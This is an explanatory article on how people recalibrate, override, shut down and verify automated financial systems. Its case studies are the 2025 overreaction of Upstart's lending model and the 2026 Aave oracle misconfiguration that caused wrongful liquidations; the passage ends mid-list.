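# Manual recalibration of automated financial systems, and who can verify their decisions

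## What does it mean to recalibrate or verify an automated financial decision?

An automated financial system is software that makes or carries out decisions about money with little or no human involvement in each decision. Lenders use these systems to approve loans and set interest rates. Trading firms use them to quote prices and place orders, and crypto lending platforms use them to sell a borrower's collateral when its value falls too far. Some of these systems use models fitted to past data, by machine learning or older statistical methods, while others only follow rules that a programmer wrote. Both kinds go wrong, and people then correct an input, change a parameter, reverse a decision or switch the system off.

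Recalibration is one such intervention, in which someone adjusts a model's outputs or parameters so that its predictions match what happens, without building a new model. Verification means establishing that a decision was correct and lawful, using evidence that does not depend on the assurances of whoever made it. An ordinary consumer loan illustrates both.

### One application, from data to decision

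Suppose someone applies online for a $10,000 loan. The lender gathers the answers on the form, a report from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of how people repay) and whatever it already knows about the applicant. The next step is underwriting. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a handbook for examiners at the US deposit insurer, defines underwriting as the process by which a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should receive a loan.

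*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Federal Reserve and two other US supervisors, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows rules.

The traditional model in consumer lending is the scorecard. According to the scoring chapter of the FDIC's manual (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, a modeller takes a sample of past accounts, sorts them into good and bad, and finds the variables that distinguish the two, such as past repayment, present debts and time with the current employer. The modeller then assigns points to each possible answer, and an applicant's score is the sum of their points. A machine-learning model can combine far more variables, in ways that no table of points could show, but when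 used for scoring it also produces one number per applicant.

According to the FDIC, most scores do little more than rank consumers by risk, so the lender needs another table or formula to convert a score into a probability of default, such as a 5% chance within a year.

The lender's rules then turn the risk estimate into a decision. The lender refuses applicants whose risk is above a cut-off, which it chooses by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra bad loans. The interest rate can depend on the same estimate. If defaulters repaid nothing and the lender had no other costs, it would need to charge 5.3% interest to break even on a group with a 5% default rate, and 8.7% on a group with an 8% rate. Real lenders recover some money from defaulters, and they add funding costs and profit to the rate. Finally, the software approves the application, refuses it or passes it to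 a person. Some banks have staff review applications whose scores fall within a set band.

A person can act at six points on this path:

| Where a person acts | In the loan example | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Correct an income that a clerk mistyped | Data correction |
| Parameters | Raise every estimated chance of default, or fit the model again | Recalibration or retraining |
| Cut-off and price | Refuse above 10% instead of 12%, or charge more at each level of risk | Policy change |
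| Portfolio | Add a fifth to the expected losses on all loans in one region | Overlay |
| Single case | Approve one applicant whom the system refused | Override |
| Off switch | Stop automated approvals and send every application to staff | Shutdown |

### Separation and calibration

Separation is how well a model ranks cases by risk. Statisticians call it discrimination, a term unrelated here to unfair treatment. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed ones. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) gives the example that among cases with a predicted risk of 0.30, roughly 30% should experience the event.

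A model can rank applicants by risk well but be poorly calibrated. For example, halving a set of accurate default estimates keeps the applicants in the same order but makes every estimate too low. Conversely, a model that gives every applicant the portfolio's average default rate can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

Calibration gets less attention than discrimination. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a medical review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of models and calibration for only 36%. The FDIC's chapter shows some of the same imbalance. It counts a new scorecard as valid if it shows separation and rank ordering on accounts that the modeller held back, and a model could pass that test even if all its probabilities were half what they should be. The chapter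 does ask for calibration separately. If a bureau's chart gives 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score and the bank is seeing 5 in 20, the bank most likely needs to recalibrate.

Company credit ratings show the difference in real data. Tasche (2012), in *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration*, sets out the default records of companies that the agency S&P had rated. Of those with a B rating at the start of 2009, 9.96% defaulted within the year; of those with the same rating at the start of 2010, 0.69% did. For the lowest grade the figures were 48.42% and 22.27%. The lowest grade was much the riskier in both years, but the default rate that went with a letter fell by a factor of two in one case and fourteen in the other. (The ranking was not perfect either. In 2009 some companies in the BBB- grade defaulted and none in BB+, the grade below it.)

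### A worked recalibration

Suppose the lender's model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, and 8% do. Before changing anything, the lender should check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the true rate were 5%, a group of 100 loans would have eight or more defaults about one time in eight, so chance could easily explain the gap. A group of 1,000 loans would have 80 or more defaults less than once in ten thousand times. Both figures assume that borrowers default independently of one another, which is doubtful in a recession.

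If the gap is real, the usual correction works on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

- at 5%, ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.944
- at 8%, ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.442
- the difference is 0.502

So the lender adds about 0.50 to every applicant's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. An applicant rated at 10% has odds of 0.111. The adjustment raises these to about 0.183, or a probability of about 15.5%. If the lender refuses anyone above 12%, it will now refuse this applicant, whom it would have accepted before the change.

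| Old estimate | New estimate | Passes a 12% cut-off before? | And after? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.3% | yes | yes |
| 7% | 11.1% | yes | yes |
| 8% | 12.6% | yes | no |
| 10% | 15.5% | yes | no |
| 20% | 29.2% | no | no |

Adding the same amount to every applicant's log-odds does not change their ranking, but the lender now refuses applicants whom the old model put between 7.6% and 12%. It could have refused the same people by keeping the old model and lowering the cut-off to 7.6%. The FDIC describes moving the cut-off as one of the most common adjustments and often the easiest. But if the lender only lowered the cut-off, any price or loss forecast it computed from the old estimates would still be too low.

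If the overall default rate rises from 5% to 8%, multiplying every applicant's probability of default by 8/5 makes little difference at 10% (16% instead of 15.5%), but it would put an applicant at 70% at 112%. Tasche also objects that this scaling carries the old overall rate into the new forecast. In his model, the odds of default in each rating grade depend on the overall default rate and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that grade occurs among survivors than among defaulters. If the likelihood ratio stays the same while the overall rate goes from 5% to 8%, every grade's log-odds of default rise by 0.50. He found that a method based on rescaling the likelihood ratio beat simple multiplication on company ratings, in a backtest he describes as rather limited.

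The shift of 0.50 brings the average to 8% only if the mix of applicants has worsened in step with the default rate. If the mix is the same as before, with half the applicants at 1% and half at 9%, the shift produces an average of 7.8%, and the lender needs about 0.52 to reach 8%. In practice, an analyst uses software to find the number. *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model* (2023), a medical study of cannabis use disorder, did this by holding the rest of the model fixed and estimating only the intercept, the constant that every case shares.

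A new scorecard usually also needs recalibration before it makes any decisions. The FDIC says a typical development sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Half of the accounts with a known outcome may therefore be bad, far more than an ordinary lender expects among its customers. Someone has to lower the predicted probabilities to match the real rate.

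An intercept shift corrects only the general level of a model's predictions. If they are too low for risky applicants and too high for safe ones, the analyst also has to change the shape of the curve. For clinical models, *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) recommends recalibration when the event is more or less common in the new population than in the old one, or when the distortion keeps the same shape from sample to sample. It advises against recalibration when the errors are erratic. That advice seems just as sound for loans, because a correction fitted to noise will not hold for the next batch of borrowers.

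### Drift

A model that was well calibrated at launch may not stay so. Drift is a change in the world or the data that makes the relationships in a model less accurate. Sometimes the applicants change, because the lender enters a new market or a competitor takes its safest customers. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) lists a test for this alongside discrimination and calibration. The test, called stability, measures how similar the population used to build the rating system is to the one on which the lender now uses it. In other cases, applicants have the same recorded characteristics as before but behave differently. The FDIC gives the example of a recession in which households pay their secured debts first, so credit card lenders are among the last to be paid.

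Some lag is unavoidable. A lender that forecasts default within a year has to wait a year to check the forecast. The FDIC says scorecards could be considered outdated the day they go into production, because they rely on long data histories and take time to build.

Correcting for drift is risky because the change may already be over. In Tasche's table, the default rate across all companies was 3.99% in 2009, 1.14% in 2010 and 0.75% in 2011. A model calibrated to the 2009 rate and left unchanged would have overstated 2010 defaults by a factor of 3.5. This is why the FDIC accepts that a bank may do nothing about a shift that is small and probably short. A model can also respond too strongly to new data without anyone adjusting it, as happened at Upstart, an American online lender.

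### Telling the interventions apart

Recalibration keeps the relationships a model has learned between applicants' characteristics and repayment, but shifts its predicted probabilities up or down, or sometimes changes the curve that maps scores to probabilities. Retraining estimates those relationships again from newer data, so it can change how applicants rank against each other. Retraining is the right remedy when drift has made the model worse at distinguishing borrowers who will repay from those who will default, but it needs enough recent loans with known outcomes, which are scarce just after conditions change.

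An overlay is a judgement-based adjustment to a model's output for a whole portfolio or segment, made without changing the model. A bank might add one when a large local employer has closed and no data yet show the effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which apply to larger UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital, class overlays as a type of post-model adjustment. The regulator expects a bank to report results with and without the adjustment and to set criteria for removing it. If a bank repeatedly needs the same adjustment, the model may need to be recalibrated or rebuilt.

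An override reverses the system's decision in a single case. The term here excludes the "model overrides" that the UK supervisor counts among its post-model adjustments. A low-side override approves someone who failed the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses someone who passed. The person making the override may have information that the model lacks. Still, the FDIC regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off, and warns that they can seriously compromise later validation because the results no longer show what the scoring system would have done alone.

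Shutdown means taking the model out of use, either entirely or for one purpose. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider such limits when they find significant errors. Applications still need decisions after a shutdown, so it only works if staff or an older system can take over.

Some models recalibrate themselves, which makes it harder to distinguish running a model from changing it. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned in *PS6/23* (2023), the feedback to banks that accompanied its principles, that a series of immaterial recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody had tested.

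How closely a person is involved while the system runs also matters. A loan officer may approve each decision before it takes effect. A risk manager may watch approval and default rates and step in when something looks wrong. A credit committee may only set limits, such as the 12% cut-off and a ceiling on total lending, and never see an application. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) make a similar division between human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, which they take from EU guidelines of 2019. The committee fits the last label only loosely, because "in command" means holding ultimate authority over the system. The paper's example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop.

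The loan officer and the risk manager see different errors. The loan officer might spot a mistyped income, but wouldn't notice from individual files that 8% of borrowers default where the model predicts 5%, because that gap only shows up across many loans. The risk manager can see the gap but would probably miss the mistyped income.

### What there is to verify

When the applicant at 10% got a loan before the recalibration, the data may have been accurate and the software may have done exactly what the lender said it did, but the model's risk estimate was still wrong. Verifying a decision therefore means answering four separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

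Checking whether the data were right takes evidence from outside the system, such as payslips, bank statements and the account records behind the credit report. The applicant often has this evidence. Running the software again will not reveal that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, because it will give the same wrong score each time. The FDIC points out that the harm from such an error depends on how much weight the formula gives to that item.

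Verifying a decision can mean checking that it was computed as stated. The checker needs the exact inputs, the versions of the model and the cut-off in force on the day of the decision, and a way to run them again. If the lender claims to have added 0.50 to the log-odds and applied a 12% cut-off, an original estimate of 10% must become 15.5%, and the application must be refused. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to confirm that calculations are accurate, controlled and auditable. For a model that recalibrates itself, this check is possible only if somebody kept the old parameters. The step that compares 15.5% with 12% is a plain rule, which the US definition of a model excludes, so a bank could validate its model thoroughly and still miss a fault in that step. Under the UK principles, banks should also have documented controls on such rules.

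A single loan cannot show whether a model is sound. If an applicant is given a 15.5% chance of default, neither repayment nor default shows whether the estimate was right. A checker needs to compare the model's estimates with the outcomes of many loans, which the Federal Reserve's guidance calls outcomes analysis. The checker also needs reasons to think that the model's design and assumptions fit its use, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. Even a long record of outcomes is incomplete, because it cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. This is known as the problem of selective labels. Explanation methods attribute a model's output to its inputs, but they do not establish that the output was accurate.

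Whether a decision is lawful depends on which rules bind the lender, which variables they forbid and how they require the lender to treat applicants. The FDIC tells examiners to expect that a bank has excluded factors that the law bars from credit decisions, such as race, and a checker can confirm this from a complete list of the model's inputs. Checking whether permitted variables together stand in for a forbidden one is harder, because it requires results broken down by group and a legal standard for judging them. Good calibration doesn't make a decision lawful, since a forbidden variable might well make the predictions more accurate.

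## What happened when Upstart's lending model overreacted?

Upstart runs an online marketplace for consumer loans. Its machine-learning models estimate each applicant's risk and set the terms, while banks, credit unions and investment funds supply much of the money. In the summer of 2025, the models began rejecting more applicants and setting higher rates in response to signs of trouble that soon faded. Upstart's staff then changed how the models respond to such signs. *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records the company's executives explaining both events to investors on 4 November 2025.

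### The third quarter of 2025

In early May, Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its underwriting model. It used neural networks (layers of simple calculations whose weights come from training data) at every level, while earlier versions used them only in the base layer. On the August earnings call (*UPST Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025), chief executive Dave Girouard credited model improvements, especially Model 22, with raising the conversion rate from 19% to 24%. The conversion rate is the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate, so it depends on both how many people get an offer and how many accept. That month, the company also raised its revenue forecast for the year from $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion.

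In the third quarter of 2025, applications rose by over 30% to more than 2 million, but the conversion rate fell. Upstart published the second-quarter loan count and conversion rate below in August (Upstart, 2025) and the third-quarter figures in November (Upstart, 2025). Dividing the loan count by the conversion rate gives the approximate number of applications.

| | April to June 2025 | July to September 2025 |
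| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | about 1.56 million | about 2.08 million |
| Conversion rate | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Loans made | 372,599 | 428,056 |
| Average loan | about $7,570 | about $6,670 |

At the old conversion rate, the third quarter's applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans. That figure probably overstates the effect of the tightening, because some of the new applicants were less likely to qualify. Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, acknowledged that the company had ended up marketing to such people.

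The models approved a slightly smaller share of applicants and offered higher rates and sometimes smaller loans. According to Gu, the drop in approvals mattered most, because an applicant who is refused can't take the loan, while a higher rate discourages only some people. Applicants with very good credit still got offers, at somewhat higher rates.

The executives attributed most of this to the Upstart Macro Index, the company's estimate of how much the economy is raising defaults among its borrowers. The index is a multiple of a fixed baseline, so 1.25 means default rates are 25% above their long-run level (Upstart, 2026). Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, said it rose by almost 0.2 during the quarter before subsiding. Girouard called the rise modest, but an increase of 0.2 adds a fifth of the baseline default rate. For example, if the index went from 1.3 to 1.5, the chance of default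 for a borrower who would have a 5% chance in normal times would rise from 6.5% to 7.5%.

The index is weak evidence that lending had become riskier, because Upstart calculates it from its own personal-loan data as a simplified version of what its models estimate. Saying the models tightened because the index rose is therefore close to saying they tightened because they estimated more risk.

Datta's second reason was that borrowers had started repaying faster. Loans repaid early earn less interest to offset defaults, so the models raised rates. He thought faster repayment was probably a good sign for credit in the longer run.

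Revenue from fees was about $259 million, roughly $16 million (6%) less than the company had expected internally. Interest on loans that Upstart held itself made up much of the difference, and total revenue was $277 million against a forecast of $280 million. The tightening reduced the company's growth somewhat, but net income was $32 million, well ahead of expectations.

### What the executives said

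An analyst asked why rivals were growing faster. Girouard replied that he didn't know how their models worked, that there is always a way for a lender to grow, and that at Upstart "we don't overrule the model." He considered the model "always right." Earlier in the call he had said it was "maybe overreacting," and he expected to end up with a model that was "a little less responsive."

Girouard described the system as working as designed. That could be true even if it overreacted, because a system built to react quickly will sometimes react to signals that fade. The "always right" claim is harder to reconcile with the rest of the call. Gu's team had already changed the calibration method by then, and they would have had little reason to do so if the old method's output needed no correction.

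Gu, who gave the most detail, said other lenders often judge credit by charge-offs (loans written off as losses), which can come 180 days after the first missed payment. Upstart instead looks at the latest repayment patterns, while holding constant thousands of variables about its borrowers. It does this to notice quickly if, say, federal employees or service workers start to miss payments. As a side effect, the system can respond to chance fluctuations.

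He said that new techniques had cut measurement error in the calibration by about half, and forecast that the improvements would reduce "unwanted" month-to-month swings in conversion caused by calibration by about 50%. He gave no data for either claim. He also said that the models' separation, their ability to rank borrowers by risk, was at its highest ever. That fits the rest of his account, since a model can rank people better than before while overestimating the overall default rate.

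The two founders differed on whether the tightening had been a mistake. Gu said that with hindsight one could call it "a bit of a false negative." Girouard rejected the term and said the model's response might prove useful later. John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found the explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Gu answered a similar objection on the call by saying that a faster system will sometimes disagree with everyone else. That is true, but a noisy system will also sometimes disagree. The signal wasn't necessarily false because it faded, since risk may have risen in July and fallen again by October.

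### How chance can look like a change in risk

Upstart's calibration method is proprietary. The following is an illustration of the general problem with invented numbers, and Upstart may do something quite different.

Suppose a lender expects 5% of 2,000 loans to default. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the observed rate, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000, or about 0.49 percentage points. If 120 of the loans (6%) default, should the lender raise its estimate to 6%?

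That depends on how much true default rates tend to vary. Suppose experience suggests that they vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Real changes and sampling noise are then about equally large, so the lender should treat roughly half of the extra point as real. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the weight to put on the new reading is:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.49²) ≈ 0.51

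The new estimate is therefore about 5.5%. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy reading back towards what the lender already expected.

The half-point difference can change the decision for applicants near a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 12% and the lender rated an applicant at 10.5% before the new data. If the lender uses 6% and shifts everyone's log-odds to match, this applicant's estimate rises to about 12.5% and the lender refuses the loan. If it uses 5.5%, the estimate rises to about 11.5% and the lender approves it.

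The right amount of shrinkage depends on the number of loans:

| Loans in the group | Standard error (points) | Weight on the new reading | Estimate after observing 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 5.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 5.5% |
| 8,000 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 5.8% |
| 32,000 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 5.9% |

Upstart said it had data on 98 million repayments, with about 105,000 more arriving each day. Gu attributed the noise to this still being a small sample of the whole economy, but sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of loans, and hardly at all on what share of the country they represent. The noise more likely came from trying to detect changes quickly and in particular groups, because there may be few recent loans to federal employees, for example. Defaults also tend to rise and fall together, so 2,000 loans carry less information than 2,000 independent cases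 would.

The table also shows why halving the measurement error is different from making a model less responsive. Without a better technique, halving the error takes four times as many loans. With half the error, the lender should react more strongly to an observed 6%, moving its estimate to 5.8% instead of 5.5%, because the reading is more reliable. If it had previously taken each reading at face value, its estimates would become steadier because the readings would vary less. But if it had already been shrinking the readings correctly, its estimates should move more than before. Gu described better measurement and Girouard described a less responsive model. Upstart may have done both, but it's unclear from the call how much of each.

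### Changing the method without overruling the model

Girouard's rule concerns overrides of single decisions, whereas Gu's fix changed how the system produces every later estimate. Suppose the applicant above applied in August, when the lender used the 6% without adjusting it. The model puts the risk at 12.5% and the software refuses the loan. In September the staff introduce shrinkage, and a similar applicant gets an estimate of 11.5% and a loan. Human judgement has changed the outcome, even though nobody overruled the model in either case.

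There are good reasons to keep staff out of individual lending decisions. Upstart earns fees when loans go through, while banks and funds carry much of the risk. If its staff approved more people whenever volume fell short of a target, those banks and funds would have reason to distrust every approval. Staff can also test a new method on past data before using it and then apply it to everyone in the same way, which they can't do with individual overrides.

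Even with a rule against overruling the model, people still influence the results. They choose how fast the model reacts, how much history it uses and how far it shrinks a new reading, and those choices can affect thousands of applicants at once. Applicants whom the old method wrongly refused benefit from the new one only if they apply again.

It is unclear from the call how much of the tightening itself was automatic. The executives mostly described the models responding to data without anyone stepping in. But Gu also said "we were knowingly making a choice with our model" to be slightly more conservative early in the quarter. That could mean that staff adjusted a setting, or that they noticed the models tightening and chose not to intervene. The remark later became important in court.

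### The lawsuit

On 7 April 2026 a shareholder, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart and four of its executives in a federal court in California. The proposed class action covers people who bought Upstart's securities between 14 May and 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes it as at least the second securities suit over the company's risk algorithms. The dispute concerns what Upstart told investors, not whether borrowers got the right decisions.

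The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* presents only Dunn's side. Dunn alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals, that Upstart therefore overstated the model's accuracy, and that the company failed to warn investors that its revenue forecast had become unrealistic. He also cites Girouard's sale of more than $13.5 million in shares during the period as evidence of a motive.

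The complaint goes further than the record of the call. It says the defendants acknowledged that they had "knowingly" calibrated the model to be more conservative. Gu said "knowingly," but "calibrated" is the plaintiff's word, and it suggests that somebody adjusted a setting. The complaint quotes Gu's remark more fully in a later paragraph, so readers can see the difference. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about legal claims against company directors and officers, repeated the paraphrase as something the company had admitted.

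The complaint also attributes the overreaction to Model 22. In the transcript, the executives refer to "our risk models" and to calibration but never mention Model 22. The plaintiff added the name in square brackets when quoting Girouard. The guess is reasonable because Model 22 was the current version, but Gu described a problem with how the system interprets economic signals, a capability he said Upstart had been building for several years. The call supports one clear episode of overreaction and a general tendency towards it, but it does not show that overreaction happened "frequently."

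Even so, Gu's remark may help the plaintiff on timing. Upstart raised its forecast on 5 August, more than a third of the way through the quarter, and Girouard said the index had risen in July and August. If the executives already knew by 5 August that the models were approving fewer people, they had a reason to be more careful with the forecast, but if they only understood this later, it was an honest mistake. Dated internal records of approval rates and model changes would help show when they knew. Outsiders don't have these records, but the plaintiff could obtain them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

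Accounts also give different figures for the fall in Upstart's share price, and both are correct. The shares closed at $46.24 on 4 November, before the results came out, and opened the next morning at $39.38, down 14.8%, the figure American Banker reported. They recovered to close that day at $41.75, down 9.7%, the figure the plaintiff relies on.

The complaint also quotes a sentence from American Banker in which the model "intentionally" tightened "the credit box." The sentence comes from a bulleted list that the publication labels as generated by AI and reviewed by editors. On the call, Gu said that risk signals had "led the model to tighten on credit," which does not indicate whether the tightening was intentional.

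### Did conversion become steadier?

Gu had predicted that calibration would cause smaller monthly swings in conversion. The company's published figures are a poor test of this, partly because the measure has changed. Upstart's results for the second quarter of 2026 give the conversion rate for the second quarter of 2025 as 21.0%, but the company originally reported 23.9% (Upstart, 2026). The number of loans is the same in both releases, so the company most likely now counts about 14% more requests for a rate. That makes it unsafe to compare the original 20.6% for the third quarter of 2025 with the newer figures.

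On the newer basis, conversion was 19.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The release gives rates for each half-year, which imply first-quarter rates of about 17.4% in 2025 and 18.6% in 2026. The 18.6% estimate is rough because the loan count includes draws on a new credit line that the conversion rate leaves out. Conversion rose by 3.6 points between the first two quarters of 2025, but by only about 1.1 points between the same quarters of 2026. The smaller rise is little evidence that conversion has become less noisy, because the larger one came with the launch of Model 22, which the company presented as a real improvement.

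Upstart may also focus less on conversion in future. PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026) reports that management said in August 2026 it was prioritizing long-term relationships with borrowers over the conversion rate on one-time loans.

The economy has continued to affect Upstart's forecasts. StatementDog's *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (UPST) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary and transcript of the August earnings call, reports that management left its forecast for the year unchanged despite a strong quarter, because the macro index had risen to 1.5. In November Upstart (2026) cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu, by then chief executive, blamed economic conditions. The new forecast implies that fees will fall about 9% from the third quarter to the fourth. Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.53 that day,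 up from 1.49 a month earlier but below its 2024 peak of 1.68. By December it was back at 1.49. These figures don't show that the fix failed, because less noise in the calibration would not prevent a fall in lending if the risk is real.

Loan performance is better evidence on calibration, although here too outsiders rely on the company's forecasts. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a corrected quarterly report, lists the groups of personal loans that the company expected to miss their target returns: those made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and those made in the fourth quarter of 2024. Loans from the third quarter of 2025 are not on the list, as one would expect if the models had been cautious enough or too cautious that summer. One passage of the original report had named the fourth quarter of 2025 instead of 2024, so an investor who read only that passage would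 have thought that the loans made just after the overreaction were doing badly.

An outsider testing Gu's claim would need the monthly calibration readings, the number of loans behind each one, and the estimates that the old and new methods produce from the same data. Upstart could run that comparison only on loans it has already made, because the people it refused in July and August 2025 never had an Upstart loan to repay.

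## Can people intervene before an automated error does its damage?

Upstart's models tightened over several weeks, so its staff had time to notice the change and alter the method. Other automated systems do most of their damage within minutes. On 10 March 2026, an agent changed two settings on Aave, a crypto lending platform, and forced the sale of about $26 million of borrowers' collateral. Trading systems at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 sent stock markets huge numbers of unintended orders.

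### A wrong price on Aave

Aave lends crypto tokens through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and apply their rules without anyone's approval. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026) describes its third version as the largest lender of this kind. Borrowers deposit collateral worth more than the loan, and Aave relies on this instead of credit scores. If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral, plus a bonus. This is called liquidation, and traders run bots that compete to do it.

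The borrowers affected that day had deposited wstETH as collateral. This token earns a return in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The return accumulates inside the token, so the amount of ether that one wstETH is worth rises slowly. At the time it was about 1.228 ether. Aave values the collateral by multiplying that rate by the dollar price of ether.

An attacker who could inflate the rate could borrow against value that didn't exist. To prevent this, Aave caps the rate, and whenever the reported rate exceeds the cap, it uses the cap instead. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an incident report by one of the firms that Aave pays to monitor risk, gives the formula:

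cap = stored rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the stored date

Someone has to update the stored rate and date from time to time. Chaos Labs, then Aave's main risk manager, built an agent to do this. Holders of Aave's token, who vote on changes to the platform, authorised the agent on the morning of 10 March, and it sent its first update about two hours later.

Neither firm's account shows that the agent used machine learning. Both firms describe a fixed calculation that went wrong in a repeatable way, although Chaos Labs had not let outsiders inspect the code.

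### How the two settings fell out of step

According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the stored rate was 1.1572. The agent was supposed to replace it with 1.2282, the market rate seven days earlier, and set the stored date to that day. But the contract lets the stored rate rise by only 3% every three days, and the target was 6.1% higher. The date had no such limit, so it was fully updated even though the rate rose only part of the way to its target.

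| | Before the update | Intended | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Stored date | over a year old | 7 days old | 7 days old |
| Cap | above the market rate | about 1.230 | 1.1939 |

Seven days of permitted growth added only 0.002 to the stored rate, so the cap was about 2.85% below the market. At that pace, the stored date would have needed to be about 18 weeks old for the cap to exceed the market rate. The old settings were out of date but had not been causing harm. Reaching the target within the contract's limit would have taken three updates over six days, each with a suitable date.

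The post-mortem attributed the incident to a "configuration misalignment" and denied any flaw in the design of the cap or of the software that calculated the update. LlamaRisk's response to the *Post-Mortem* (2026) blamed that software, because the 3% limit was a known and unchanging property of the contract. LlamaRisk's argument is more convincing, because a program that writes to a contract has to respect the contract's limits, and the remedies that Chaos Labs later proposed included changes to its own calculation.

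### What the liquidations cost

Suppose a borrower has deposited 100 wstETH and owes 115 ether, and the liquidation threshold is 95%. The debt may then be at most 95% of the collateral's value. Aave expresses the margin as a health factor and allows liquidation when it falls below 1:

- at the market rate, 100 × 1.228 × 0.95 / 115 = 1.014
- at the capped rate, 100 × 1.194 × 0.95 / 115 = 0.986

The update alone exposes this borrower to liquidation. If a liquidator now repays 50 ether of the debt, Aave transfers collateral that it values at 50 ether plus a 1% bonus. At the capped rate, that is 50.5 / 1.194, or about 42.3 wstETH, which is actually worth 51.9 ether. The borrower loses about 1.9 ether, of which 0.5 is the bonus and 1.4 comes from the wrong price. That is about a quarter of the borrower's own stake of 7.8 ether, which is the collateral's value of 122.8 minus the debt of 115.

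Borrowers reach such thin margins by depositing wstETH, borrowing ether against it, using the ether to buy more wstETH, and depositing that too. Chiu and Danisman found that many Aave users borrow this way and that liquidations come in concentrated waves. An error of under 3% would have had little effect on borrowers with wider margins.

In the real incident, liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt. LlamaRisk puts the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million, made up of $760,806 in excess collateral and $266,989 in bonuses. That is 3.9% of the debt repaid, the same proportion as in the example. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) gives the volume of the liquidations, $26 million, as the combined loss of 34 accounts. The borrowers gave up that much collateral, but most of it paid off their own debts.

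### Containment, correction and compensation

| Time on 10 March (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:46 | The update takes effect and liquidations begin |
| 11:48 | The last of 47 liquidations |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused all its automated updates |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has found the cause |
| 15:53 | Staff correct the settings by hand and the right price returns |

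LlamaRisk says it noticed the liquidations within minutes, but by then they were almost certainly over. Pausing the agent could only prevent further bad updates.

Aave's risk managers did limit one other risk. While Aave undervalued wstETH, someone could have borrowed more of it than their collateral justified, so the managers cut the total that users could borrow to one token in each of the two affected markets. Aave ended the day with no unpaid debts.

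The next day TokenLogic, a firm that works on Aave's finances, proposed in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) that the platform's treasury refund the affected borrowers about 513 ether. Aave had already recovered 141.6 ether from a company that assembles blocks of transactions, and 13.3 ether in its own liquidation fees. One trader later returned another 41.6 ether after negotiations, leaving a net cost of about 317 ether, or roughly $650,000 at the price on the day of the error.

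The treasury belongs to Aave's token holders, who hadn't made the mistake. One forum member supported the refunds but wanted whoever was responsible to repay the money, arguing that a provider whose errors the treasury always covers has no financial reason to test more carefully. Replying in the *Post-Mortem* thread (2026), Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator of the software. It said recovered funds and the treasury would cover the refunds, and offered no money of its own.

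### What outsiders could check

Anyone can read the settings that reached the blockchain and recalculate the cap from them. LlamaRisk could verify what the agent had done this way, but only Chaos Labs could explain why the agent had done it, because LlamaRisk could not examine the agent's internal parameters or the code that had produced the settings. This obstacle is common with proprietary systems.

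Two weeks earlier, LlamaRisk had raised a similar complaint about another Chaos Labs program, which was supposed to raise the cost of borrowing when too little money was left for depositors to withdraw. In February, the program had instead lowered that cost during a shortage and left it below the published minimum for more than 125 hours. Still, LlamaRisk could show only that the results didn't match the specification.

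Its main proposal after the March error was to simulate every update before execution. Chaos Labs would run the update on a copy of the live blockchain and check whether the new cap was above the current market rate. With a cap of 1.194 and a market rate of 1.228, the check would have failed. LlamaRisk also asked for:

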